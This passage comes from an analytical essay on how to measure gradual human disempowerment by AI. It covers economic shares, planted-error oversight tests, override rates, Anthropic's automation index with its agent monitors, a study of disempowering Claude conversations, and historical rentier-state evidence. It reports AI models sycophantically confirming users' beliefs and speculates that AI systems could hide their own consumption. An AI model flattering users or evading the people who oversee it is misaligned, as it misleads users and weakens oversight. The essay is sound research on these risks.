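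This calculation leaves out taxes. Suppose people lose a fraction *l* of their share to AI systems in each generation, and taxes return a fraction *t* of the AI systems' share to people. People's share, *h*, stops changing when losses equal returns:

*l* × *h* = *t* × (1 − *h*), so *h* = *t* / (*t* + *l*)

With a loss of 1 per cent and no taxes, people's share shrinks towards zero, as Millidge says. If taxes return 1 per cent, the share settles at a half, and if they return 10 per cent, it settles at about 91 per cent. With a loss of 50 per cent, taxes would have to return 50 per cent to keep the share at a half. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a state could and would keep collecting such taxes. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay doubted this, because AI systems could disguise their own consumption as business costs, much as companies do.

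The historical example is weaker than the mathematics. Commenters on Millidge's post objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and others replied that people notice only the families that kept their wealth. Neither side had figures for what happened to a typical landowner. Those who owned land under growing cities did extremely well, including the Grosvenors, whose estate covered much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Taxes on inherited estates contributed to the decline of many other landowners, which suggests politics mattered as well as markets.

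People who argue from the example of the aristocrats disagree about how badly industrialisation turned out for them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms. Millidge thinks their descendants probably live better than they would have without industrialisation. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent forever.

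The aristocrats lost their share to other people, who could own factories. AI systems can't, so the parallel is incomplete unless the law changes or ownership stops mattering. Millidge's best argument is that ownership may stop mattering, in which case people could lose control of their capital without selling any of it. Shareholders already find it hard to control managers, who know far more about the business, and they would find it harder still to control AI systems that worked faster than they could follow.

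### An indicator that would separate the two views

Davidson and Millidge both expect labour's share of income to fall, so measuring it can't settle this dispute. Ownership records don't help either, because as long as only people and their institutions can legally own things, the records will list only them as owners, whoever controls the resources.

The proportion of capital income that human owners can redirect would separate Davidson's view from Millidge's. Redirectable income would include dividends, interest and rent that people can spend as they like. It would also include profits that companies keep, but only if owners could make the company pay them out or use them differently. To find out whether owners could do this, researchers could look for cases in which shareholders overruled a company's management or its AI systems, and check whether the money then went where the shareholders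 wanted. As wages shrink, the proportion should stay high on Davidson's view but fall on Millidge's, even if people still legally own all the shares.

Nobody publishes that figure, so the best available substitute is to compare labour's share of output with household consumption's share of GDP. Since 1960 labour's share of American business output has fallen by about 13 percentage points, while consumption has risen from about 61 to 68 per cent of GDP. Income from capital and government benefits has evidently made up for the missing wages, as Davidson would predict. But other people received that income, and for almost all of those years no AI system could have competed with them for it. The evidence would favour Millidge if both shares fell for a decade or more and owners who tried to take their money out of AI companies could not get it.

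## Indicators of human control over decisions, institutions and culture

Control over a court ruling, a research programme or a newspaper is rarely as easy to trace as spending, which is recorded in accounts. Organisations can easily measure how much they use AI, but this is a poor sign of how much influence people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticises many proposed metrics for not separating uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everybody let AI write all their code, they would not necessarily lose anything important, and many would be glad to have the work done. Boudreaux, who helped build the model of decisive coalitions, told RAND's interviewer that AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations that he never thought he could.

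A commenter on the blog post makes the same point with musical instruments. Composing with only one's voice is very hard, and a piano lets people write music that nobody could sing. Programming sound waves directly is more powerful in principle, since it can produce any sound, but hardly anyone could write a tune that way. A pianist depends on a machine for every note but still has more control than a singer, because she can aim for a particular result and hear when she misses it.

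Adoption figures therefore need other evidence, and the post suggests interviews and other social research with the people who use AI in a given sector. It also lists three signs that these users may be losing control: they become less able to predict what a system will do, they say they feel disempowered, or they approve its decisions without checking them.

### Prediction, self-report and planted errors

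The post illustrates prediction with an artist who has a particular picture in mind. She is empowered if she can paint it, but her work is closer to a curator's if she types prompts into an image generator until something attractive appears. Researchers could ask users to describe the result they expect before they see it, then compare the description with the result. People who can't predict a system's results at all can hardly be aiming for them, but good predictions don't prove control, since a prisoner may know when the guards will come round.

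Self-reports are easier to collect but less reliable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report published in February 2026 by the AI company Anthropic that relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. People may similarly misjudge how much control they still have.

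Satisfaction can even be higher where the risk to human control is greater. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave more approval than average to the conversations most likely to disempower them.

Planted errors can be used to measure human oversight without asking the overseers about it. Evaluators mix cases that should be rejected into an overseer's ordinary work and count how many the overseer catches. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with diagnostic categories that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists were free to disagree with any of them. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced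 about 45 per cent.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors an official catches. One who catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80 per cent, but his true rate could easily be anywhere between 56 and 94 per cent. If he catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent. The planted errors also have to be rare, because people look harder for things they often find. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. An office that plants errors in every tenth file will therefore overestimate how alert its staff are on a normal day.

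Another commenter on the blog post, who has published on oversight failures, thinks such tests would catch many of them but would be better at catching those that are easy to anticipate. The tests would also miss problems in the institution around the overseer. Staff may notice a mistake and say nothing because reporting it could make the organisation liable, or they may report it and wait months for a response. A fuller test would follow the planted error until somebody corrected it.

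### Overrides, time and authority

Boudreaux suggests watching three trends inside organisations: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He cares more about the direction of these trends than their current level, since he expects any loss of control to come from many small, sensible decisions to delegate.

A falling override rate can mean that people have stopped checking or that the system has stopped making mistakes. The table shows a benefits office that handles 1,000 recommendations a year, with two possible versions of the following year.

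| | First year | Second year, better system | Second year, less careful staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Errors that take effect | 20 | 4 | 84 |

The override rate falls by 80% in both versions. In one, the staff have as much control as before and make fewer mistakes, while in the other they have nearly given up control. The office's records would not show which had happened, because they leave out errors that nobody caught. Planting errors and counting how many the staff catch would show it within weeks.

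Decision time is easier to interpret, at least at the extremes. An official with 400 files and an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process, but no doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time is much weaker evidence that an official reviewed a file, since he may have left it open without reading it.

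On authority, Boudreaux asks whether an AI system handles one task or many. An organisation could list the kinds of decision each system may make without human approval, and record which of these permissions it has ever withdrawn. People still control authority that they extend and sometimes take back. If an organisation has never withdrawn a permission, it may have had no reason to, or it may no longer be able to manage without the system.

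He also says that he sets out his own ideas before consulting a model, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it produces. An office could turn this habit into a measurement by asking staff, for a random sample of files, to record one decision before they see the model's recommendation and another afterwards. How often they switch to the model's answer would estimate its influence over them, including in cases where they believe they agreed with it all along. If they switch just as readily when the recommendation is a planted error, they are deferring to the model rather than learning from it.

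RAND's researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. The audits were still a plan when Boudreaux described them in June 2026, and he gave no measurements for any of the three trends.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures from inside an organisation. In September 2026 it introduced a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level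 prompt while a person supervises.

By August 2026, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1 per cent in March, which makes the rise slightly faster.

Anthropic made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models to do the rating, according to its post on the index. Records have an advantage over a staff survey because they don't depend on how accurately people remember events. But they are best at showing what people wrote down. A supervisor who thought hard about a result before approving it may leave the same one-word message as a supervisor who did not read it. Outsiders also can't repeat the ratings without access to the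 records.

"Leads" is ambiguous because AL4 would cover two different degrees of human control. A researcher might write a high-level prompt, understand the result and send it back when it is wrong, like the business owner who leaves daily decisions to a manager. Or the researcher might write the same prompt and accept whatever comes back, like the official who approves recommendations unread.

The percentage can also rise without people giving anything up. If researchers lead 100 projects and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent, and people still lead the original 100. If Claude had taken over 26 of the 100, its share would be the same. It also matters which projects Claude leads. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of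 what each occupation involves. Such a list could separate "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". A company could hand over nearly all of the first and keep control of its research, but it would be much harder to say it had kept control if it handed over the second.

The monitoring figures that Anthropic published with the index are more informative about supervision. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An online monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, to people.

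People therefore look directly at only a tiny fraction of what the agents do. They may still have control, just as a bank can control its payments by checking only the suspicious ones, but this depends on whether the 50 cases they see are the ones that need human review. Anthropic could test this by planting bad behaviour among the transcripts and counting how much of it reaches the human reviewers.

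### How much say workers want

A different approach is to ask workers how much of a task they want to keep. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels. At H1, AI does the whole task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input, at H3 the human and AI work as equal partners, at H4 the AI needs substantial human input to finish, and at H5 the task depends on the person throughout. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which level they wanted for tasks they did, and 52 AI experts which level the technology called for. The ratings covered 844 tasks.

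Equal partnership was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers wanted more human agency than the experts considered necessary on nearly half of the tasks.

The experts estimated how much human involvement the technology needs, and the workers said how much they want. If a worker wants H4 but the technology needs only H2, a lower level of involvement, she keeps her say only as long as her employer allows it. This gap would be a useful indicator because it identifies, before any influence is lost, the jobs in which people could lose it against their wishes.

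Neither rating records how people do the tasks now, so the survey can't show whether anyone has lost influence. A third rating would supply this, and repeated surveys could then track the gap between how much control workers want and how much they have. That gap may close because employers give workers more control, or because workers get used to having less and stop asking for more. Following the same people over time and keeping their original answers would help to separate these two causes. The expert ratings also need regular updating, since they describe the AI agents of early 2025.

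### Conversations with Claude

The largest body of evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two contributors to the 2025 gradual disempowerment paper. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, somebody who wants to protect a forest might ask AI to draft a public comment about a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position and they send it, they are disempowered in this sense, even if they could have written a better one.

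Empowerment in this sense differs from human influence. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values counts as empowered, though he can change very little. The person who sent the mistaken comment may have a lot of influence, if the council reads it and clears the forest, but has no control over what that influence does. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. The paper's example is navigating by the stars, which hardly matters to someone who has GPS. Whether people could manage if the GPS stopped is a separate question, but it is relevant to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

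A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential: distorting the user's picture of reality, taking over their value judgements, and taking over their value-laden actions. In a severe case of the first kind, the AI might confirm the user's belief that the government is plotting against them. The researchers used the ratings and anonymised summaries of groups of similar conversations, and did not read users' conversations without permission.

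Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Software development made up about 40 per cent of all use, so an average across all conversations can fall just because more programmers sign up.

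The most common problem was the AI emphatically agreeing with what users already believed, rather than inventing facts. Users typically sought out this agreement and built on it. In other conversations, users asked dozens of times for word-for-word scripts to send to a romantic partner. Some later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The study also looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as expressions of regret or real-world action based on a false belief. It detected realised distortion of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and realised distortion of actions in 0.018 per cent, but no realised distortion of value judgements. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who follow bad advice may never return to complain, or may never realise it was bad.

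Errors in the ratings could push the figures the other way. The researchers compared the AI's ratings with human ones and found that over 95 per cent were within one level of each other. This is a weak test for severe cases on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are also rare enough that a low rate of false alarms could distort the figures. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the highest rate the study found.

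Gradual disempowerment should produce a trend over time, but the evidence on trends is more limited. In conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them. The mix of users who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters. Repeating the December analysis on random samples every year would measure the trend much better.

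### Laws, courts and public comments

Laws and rulings look easy to study because governments already publish them in full. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop. Citizens make demands through votes, petitions, lawsuits and public comments, and institutions turn these into decisions, then explain the decisions so that people can contest them. The researchers argue that AI can break the connections between these stages even if each thing it writes is harmless.

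This could happen with public comments on proposed regulations. Officials tend to read a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its sender knows and cares about the subject. Once most people use AI to write their letters, length and polish will no longer be evidence of either, even if the agency has verified that each letter comes from a real person. The number of comments could then rise every year while officials learned less from them. AI could also help a resident who writes badly get her point across for the first time. Comment counts only measure participation, so to measure influence, researchers would compare each draft regulation with the final version and see which comments, if any, had changed it.

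The complexity of legislation is another possible indicator, because legislators can't control laws they don't understand. But legislation was becoming more complex long before chatbots existed. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz et al., 2020) found that the text of US federal statutes grew by about half between 1994 and 2018. AI could make laws even longer, but it could also help legislators understand them. Asking a sample of legislators what a bill would do, with and without AI help, would be more informative than counting its words.

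The share of laws that AI drafts would also be easy to misread. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law written by ChatGPT, which stopped the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had requested the draft and told his colleagues only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário chose the law's purpose and his colleagues could have voted it down, but an indicator of authorship would still put AI's share at 100 per cent. Rosário did not choose all of the detail, though, since he said the draft contained ideas that had not occurred to him. It would be more useful to measure how many provisions nobody asked for, and whether anyone noticed them before they became law.

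People affected by court rulings can sometimes check them. Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. The judges later said that members of their staff had used AI to prepare the drafts. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review, so the judges' signatures were not evidence of control. Since the lawyers' objections worked, courts could record how often people challenge AI-assisted rulings and how often they succeed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that this sort of correction will fail as decisions become too numerous and opaque to audit.

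Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI advice, and thinks voters may feel better represented at first. In the interview with Wiblin, he also predicts that competitive pressure will prevent whichever party wins from slowing automation, whatever it promised. The amount policy changes when the governing party changes could therefore serve as a nearly direct measure of voters' influence. If parties with opposite promises on automation do much the same thing in office, voters' choice between them made little difference. Researchers would need data from many elections to be confident, and would have to account for parties that already agreed.

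### The share of text that AI writes

For culture, the obvious indicator is the proportion of writing that comes from AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated this for several kinds of document up to September 2024. The method compares word frequencies in a whole collection with those in text known to be written by humans or by AI, so it can estimate the collection's AI share without classifying each document. By late 2024, AI had written or substantially modified about 18 per cent of the text in consumers' financial complaints, up to 24 per cent in corporate press releases and about 14 per cent in United Nations press releases.

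These estimates measure how much people used AI, so they have the flaw described in the blog post. A customer who knows what the bank did wrong and has AI put the complaint into formal English has probably gained influence. The estimates also get harder to make as models change and people adopt the models' phrasing.

The human share of published writing can differ greatly from the human share of what people read. Graphite, a marketing company, ran an AI detector over a large sample of web articles in 2025 and estimated that AI was producing about half of new ones. In a companion analysis, it found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Humans would therefore appear to have lost about half of this part of culture if measured by new articles, but about a seventh if articles were weighted by how likely readers are to come across them.

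Neither count measures how AI changes what people write themselves. A columnist who asks a chatbot what to think and then writes the column himself adds nothing to AI's share of text. One such effect is what Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call belief homogenisation, in which people who consult similarly trained models may come to express a narrower range of ideas. Researchers could look for this by measuring how varied people's arguments on a subject are, ideally in comparison with a randomly chosen group who work without AI. As in the persuasion experiments, this would not separate manipulation from learning.

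### Combining the indicators

These partial indicators could be combined into an index. Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that Deger Turan, a co-author of the 2025 paper and head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying with others to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud had no values to report at that stage. He called the problem very hard because the builders must define what it means for a group to want something, then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. He also doubted that a fixed list of statistics would measure the right things, citing the employment rate as one that "might not really matter".

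Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, presented at a conference on AI ethics in 2025, propose an index of how power is distributed among academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It would describe each group's power over each of the others in six dimensions taken largely from Dahl:

- the resources it has
- the means it uses to exploit them
- the range of behaviour it can affect
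- how far it changes the probability of that behaviour
- what exerting the power costs it
- what complying costs the other group

Four groups have 12 such relationships between them, so the full index would need at least 72 entries. Kim and colleagues have published a framework, which is the first of ten steps in the standard handbook on composite indices, but no values. They recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous surveys.

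Their index would measure something different from gradual disempowerment. It defines power as a relation "among human actors", so under that definition AI systems can't hold any. The index would clearly show technology companies gaining power over everybody else. But if all four groups came to rely on AI systems that none of them could direct, it might show no change in their power over one another. The Gradual Disempowerment Index would have to cover that second case, or it would measure only which people have more power than others.

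Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions of power may not be comparable on a single scale, and they would publish a profile of each group as well as any total. Averaging the scores does not address this problem, because it treats a gain in one area as making up for an equal loss in another. Human influence scores of 0.7 in the economy, the state and culture average 0.7, but so do scores of 1, 1 and 0.1. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores' product, is still 0.7 in the first case but only 0.46 in the second. The United Nations adopted this method for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

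The right way to combine the scores into an index depends on how the economy, the state and culture affect each other, which is part of what people disagree about. If a loss of human influence in one spreads to the others, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the lowest score matters most. If a state that still answers to its voters can rein in companies, the state's score matters most, and the others can fall for a while without much harm. The index's designer therefore has to take a position on the gradual disempowerment hypothesis before measuring it.

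The choice of scale raises a similar problem. When the benefits office's override rate drops from 9 to 1.8 per cent, its score falls by about 7 points if the scale runs from 0 to 100 per cent. If the designers instead set the top of the scale at 10 per cent, because no office has ever exceeded that rate, the score falls by 72 points, which may outweigh changes in the other indicators.

Averaging indicators could also repeat the mistake of treating AI adoption as a loss of human control. Claude's share of research, the number of decisions AI makes alone and the proportion of AI-written text all rise when people use AI more, whatever happens to their control. Because each of these figures measures adoption, an index made mostly of them would climb steadily, and the agreement between seemingly independent series would look like strong evidence of lost control.

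## Historical evidence that influence follows dependence

Several of the economic indicators, such as labour's share of income and the taxes people pay on their work, measure how much institutions need people. They are signs of influence only if people lose influence over an institution when it needs them less. Nobody can test this causal premise on a society that AI already runs, but there is evidence from before AI, from governments that managed without their citizens' taxes and others that stopped needing citizens as soldiers.

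### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, such as the profits of selling oil abroad, instead of from taxing its own population. Usually only a few of its inhabitants help produce this income. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that relies on taxes from AI companies to be much the same, with little incentive to represent its citizens.

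*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) describes several ways oil might keep a government authoritarian. A government with oil revenue can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, or pay for a larger security force. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the educated, specialised workforce that can bargain with a government.

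Some of the country studies he cites fit the causal premise well. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand found the reverse in Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not asked for parliaments.

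Ross tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He checked whether fuel exports predicted the score five years later, controlling for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the year. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports lowered the score by 0.49. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, lost 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. The theory predicts this, because farming employs many people and its income seldom goes straight to the state.

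The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross's model implies that if a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its score would fall by 0.93 within five years. If the average income were $8,000, the fall would be 0.16.

Taxation seems to explain only a small part of oil's effect. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with a score 0.2 higher a year later, but the association disappeared when he used a lag of two or three years. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise straight away or not at all.

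A later experiment gives better evidence about taxation. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel reported on a property tax campaign in a large Congolese city, where collectors visited randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of it, an increase of roughly a third. So taxing people can make them demand more of a government. However, the experiment measured participation, which may not change what officials do.

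### Comparing countries with their own past

Ross's main estimates rely partly on comparisons between countries, which may differ in ways he did not measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Researchers can reduce this problem with fixed effects, which remove each country's permanent characteristics by using only its changes over time. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant.

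Haber and Menaldo's central argument in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) was that comparing countries cannot show what resources cause, because a country's reliance on resources is partly a result of its other characteristics. They compiled data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource income seemed to go with less democracy in eight countries and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the remaining 26. In a regression covering 163 countries with fixed effects, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person went with a gain in democracy of 0.055 points on a 100-point scale over the following year. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

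Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They noted that countries produced almost no oil for most of the 200 years covered. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil weakens democracy by freeing governments from relying on taxpayers, it could do so only once governments were getting the money.

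The rate at which countries became democratic fits this account:

| Chance of a democratic transition per year | Without significant oil | With over $100 of oil income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

After 1980, the rate was 3.51 per cent below a threshold of $500 of oil per person and 0.74 per cent above it.

The two pairs of researchers disagree mainly about what to compare an oil state with. Haber and Menaldo compared it mostly with its own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic over time, so oil seemed to have done no harm. Andersen and Ross replied that this was like judging a drug by looking only at the patients who took it. Countries without oil had made much more progress towards democracy over the same years, and Andersen and Ross took that progress as the best guide to what the oil states would have done without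 oil.

They seem right about this, because the causal premise is also about what would have happened otherwise. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil states with their neighbours in some tests, but they didn't allow the effect of oil to change over time. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect to change after 1980, the difference between the periods was negative in all four versions they ran and significant in three.

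Their estimates depend on the year in which they place the change. With fixed effects and a one-year delay, oil's overall effect is clearly negative only if the change comes in 1982 or later. In another version, a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers the democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the change comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. They also admit that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change. They estimate that oil accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy over time within oil-producing countries after 1984, so governments' need for tax revenue is at most one influence among many.

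Later research has not settled the matter, and Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, judge that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade or more earlier. Latin America does not fit the theory well, since Thad Dunning showed, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Measurement is part of the problem. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* points out that the main theories concern how government revenue divides between taxes and other income, and that poor data have hampered the research. Oil income per person is only a rough substitute for that division, because a country can sell a lot of oil and still tax its citizens heavily.

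Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* finds no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence for the narrower claim that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

### Failing to gain influence and losing it

The narrower claim is about people who never had much influence, whereas gradual disempowerment is about people losing influence they already have. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil income keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies. In the figures Ross used in 2001, fuel exports were 13 per cent of GDP in Norway and 12 per cent in Iran, though the Iranian figure was from 1983. Norway already had a strong parliament when it found oil, and it kept that strong parliament afterwards.

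The Kuwaiti merchants are a better example of lost influence. Before oil, the ruler depended on them for customs duties and loans, and in 1938 they led a movement that won an elected council, though he dissolved it within months. Oil revenue later ended his dependence on their money. The state gave the merchants contracts and protected their businesses from foreign competition, so they ended up with more wealth but less say in government, which is close to what relative disempowerment would look like. But they were a small elite in a country with few formal institutions, and Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since, though the emir suspended it in 2024.

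### Mass armies

Governments have also needed their citizens as soldiers. From the mid-nineteenth century, railways let governments move and supply armies of millions. In the late twentieth century, guided missiles and other precise weapons made such armies less useful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, traces this rise and fall. If influence follows dependence, ordinary people should have gained influence over their governments in the era of mass armies and lost some of it afterwards.

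Scheve and Stasavage looked for such gains in taxes on the rich. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), they compared top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They found strong evidence that mobilising for mass warfare raised these rates, and little evidence that extending the vote did. Their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016) argues the same about income tax. The top American rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918, while rates in countries that did not mobilise for the First World War rose much less.

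The explanation they favour is only partly about leverage. They argue that mass conscription gave supporters of high taxes a persuasive argument that if the state took the labour of the poor, fairness required it to take the wealth of the rich too. This argument could win over voters and politicians even if soldiers could not refuse to fight. If it was the main cause, the causal premise correctly describes what happened but only partly explains it.

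The evidence on political rights is more mixed. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war, and to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were too young to qualify, although the state had depended heavily on them. More than a million Indian soldiers served overseas in the same war, but in 1919 Britain gave India only limited reforms, along with a law that allowed detention without trial. New Zealand's women had won the vote in 1893 without any war. Being needed may have helped people gain rights, but it was neither enough nor always necessary.

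The end of conscription tests the hypothesis more directly, because governments stopped needing people as conscripts. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top rate of income tax fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. The tax cut fits the hypothesis, although slow growth and a change in economic thinking may explain it just as well. But no Western democracy took the vote away from citizens when it stopped conscripting them. Either rights can outlast the dependence that helped to create them, or these governments still needed people enough in other ways.

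Competition between states might eventually erode such rights. In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that international competition can shape how states are organised internally, because technology affects which arrangements make a state strong. When strength depends on millions of willing soldiers and workers, a state that treats them well may have an advantage. If machines can do the fighting and the work, that advantage shrinks, and a government that spends heavily on its citizens could fall behind. Fifty years in which nobody lost the vote do not refute this argument, because it concerns long-run pressure.

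### How much influence American voters have

Tax rates and democracy scores measure influence only indirectly. The best-known attempt to estimate citizens' influence over policy more directly is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among people with middling incomes and among the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income). They also built an index of the positions of powerful interest groups.

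The estimates below give the change in the probability of adoption as support goes from its lowest level to its highest.

| | Considered alone | With all three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that average citizens appear to have a lot of influence when their views are considered alone. But those views closely resemble the views of the affluent, with a correlation of 0.78. Among policies with similar support from the affluent and from interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

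In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argued that average citizens are nevertheless well represented, because they and the affluent tend to rank policies in the same order even when their levels of support differ. Suppose 80 per cent of the affluent and 60 per cent of average citizens want policy A, while 50 per cent of the affluent and 30 per cent of average citizens want policy B. The groups are 20 points apart on both policies, but a government that listened only to the affluent would still be more likely to adopt A, which average citizens also prefer.

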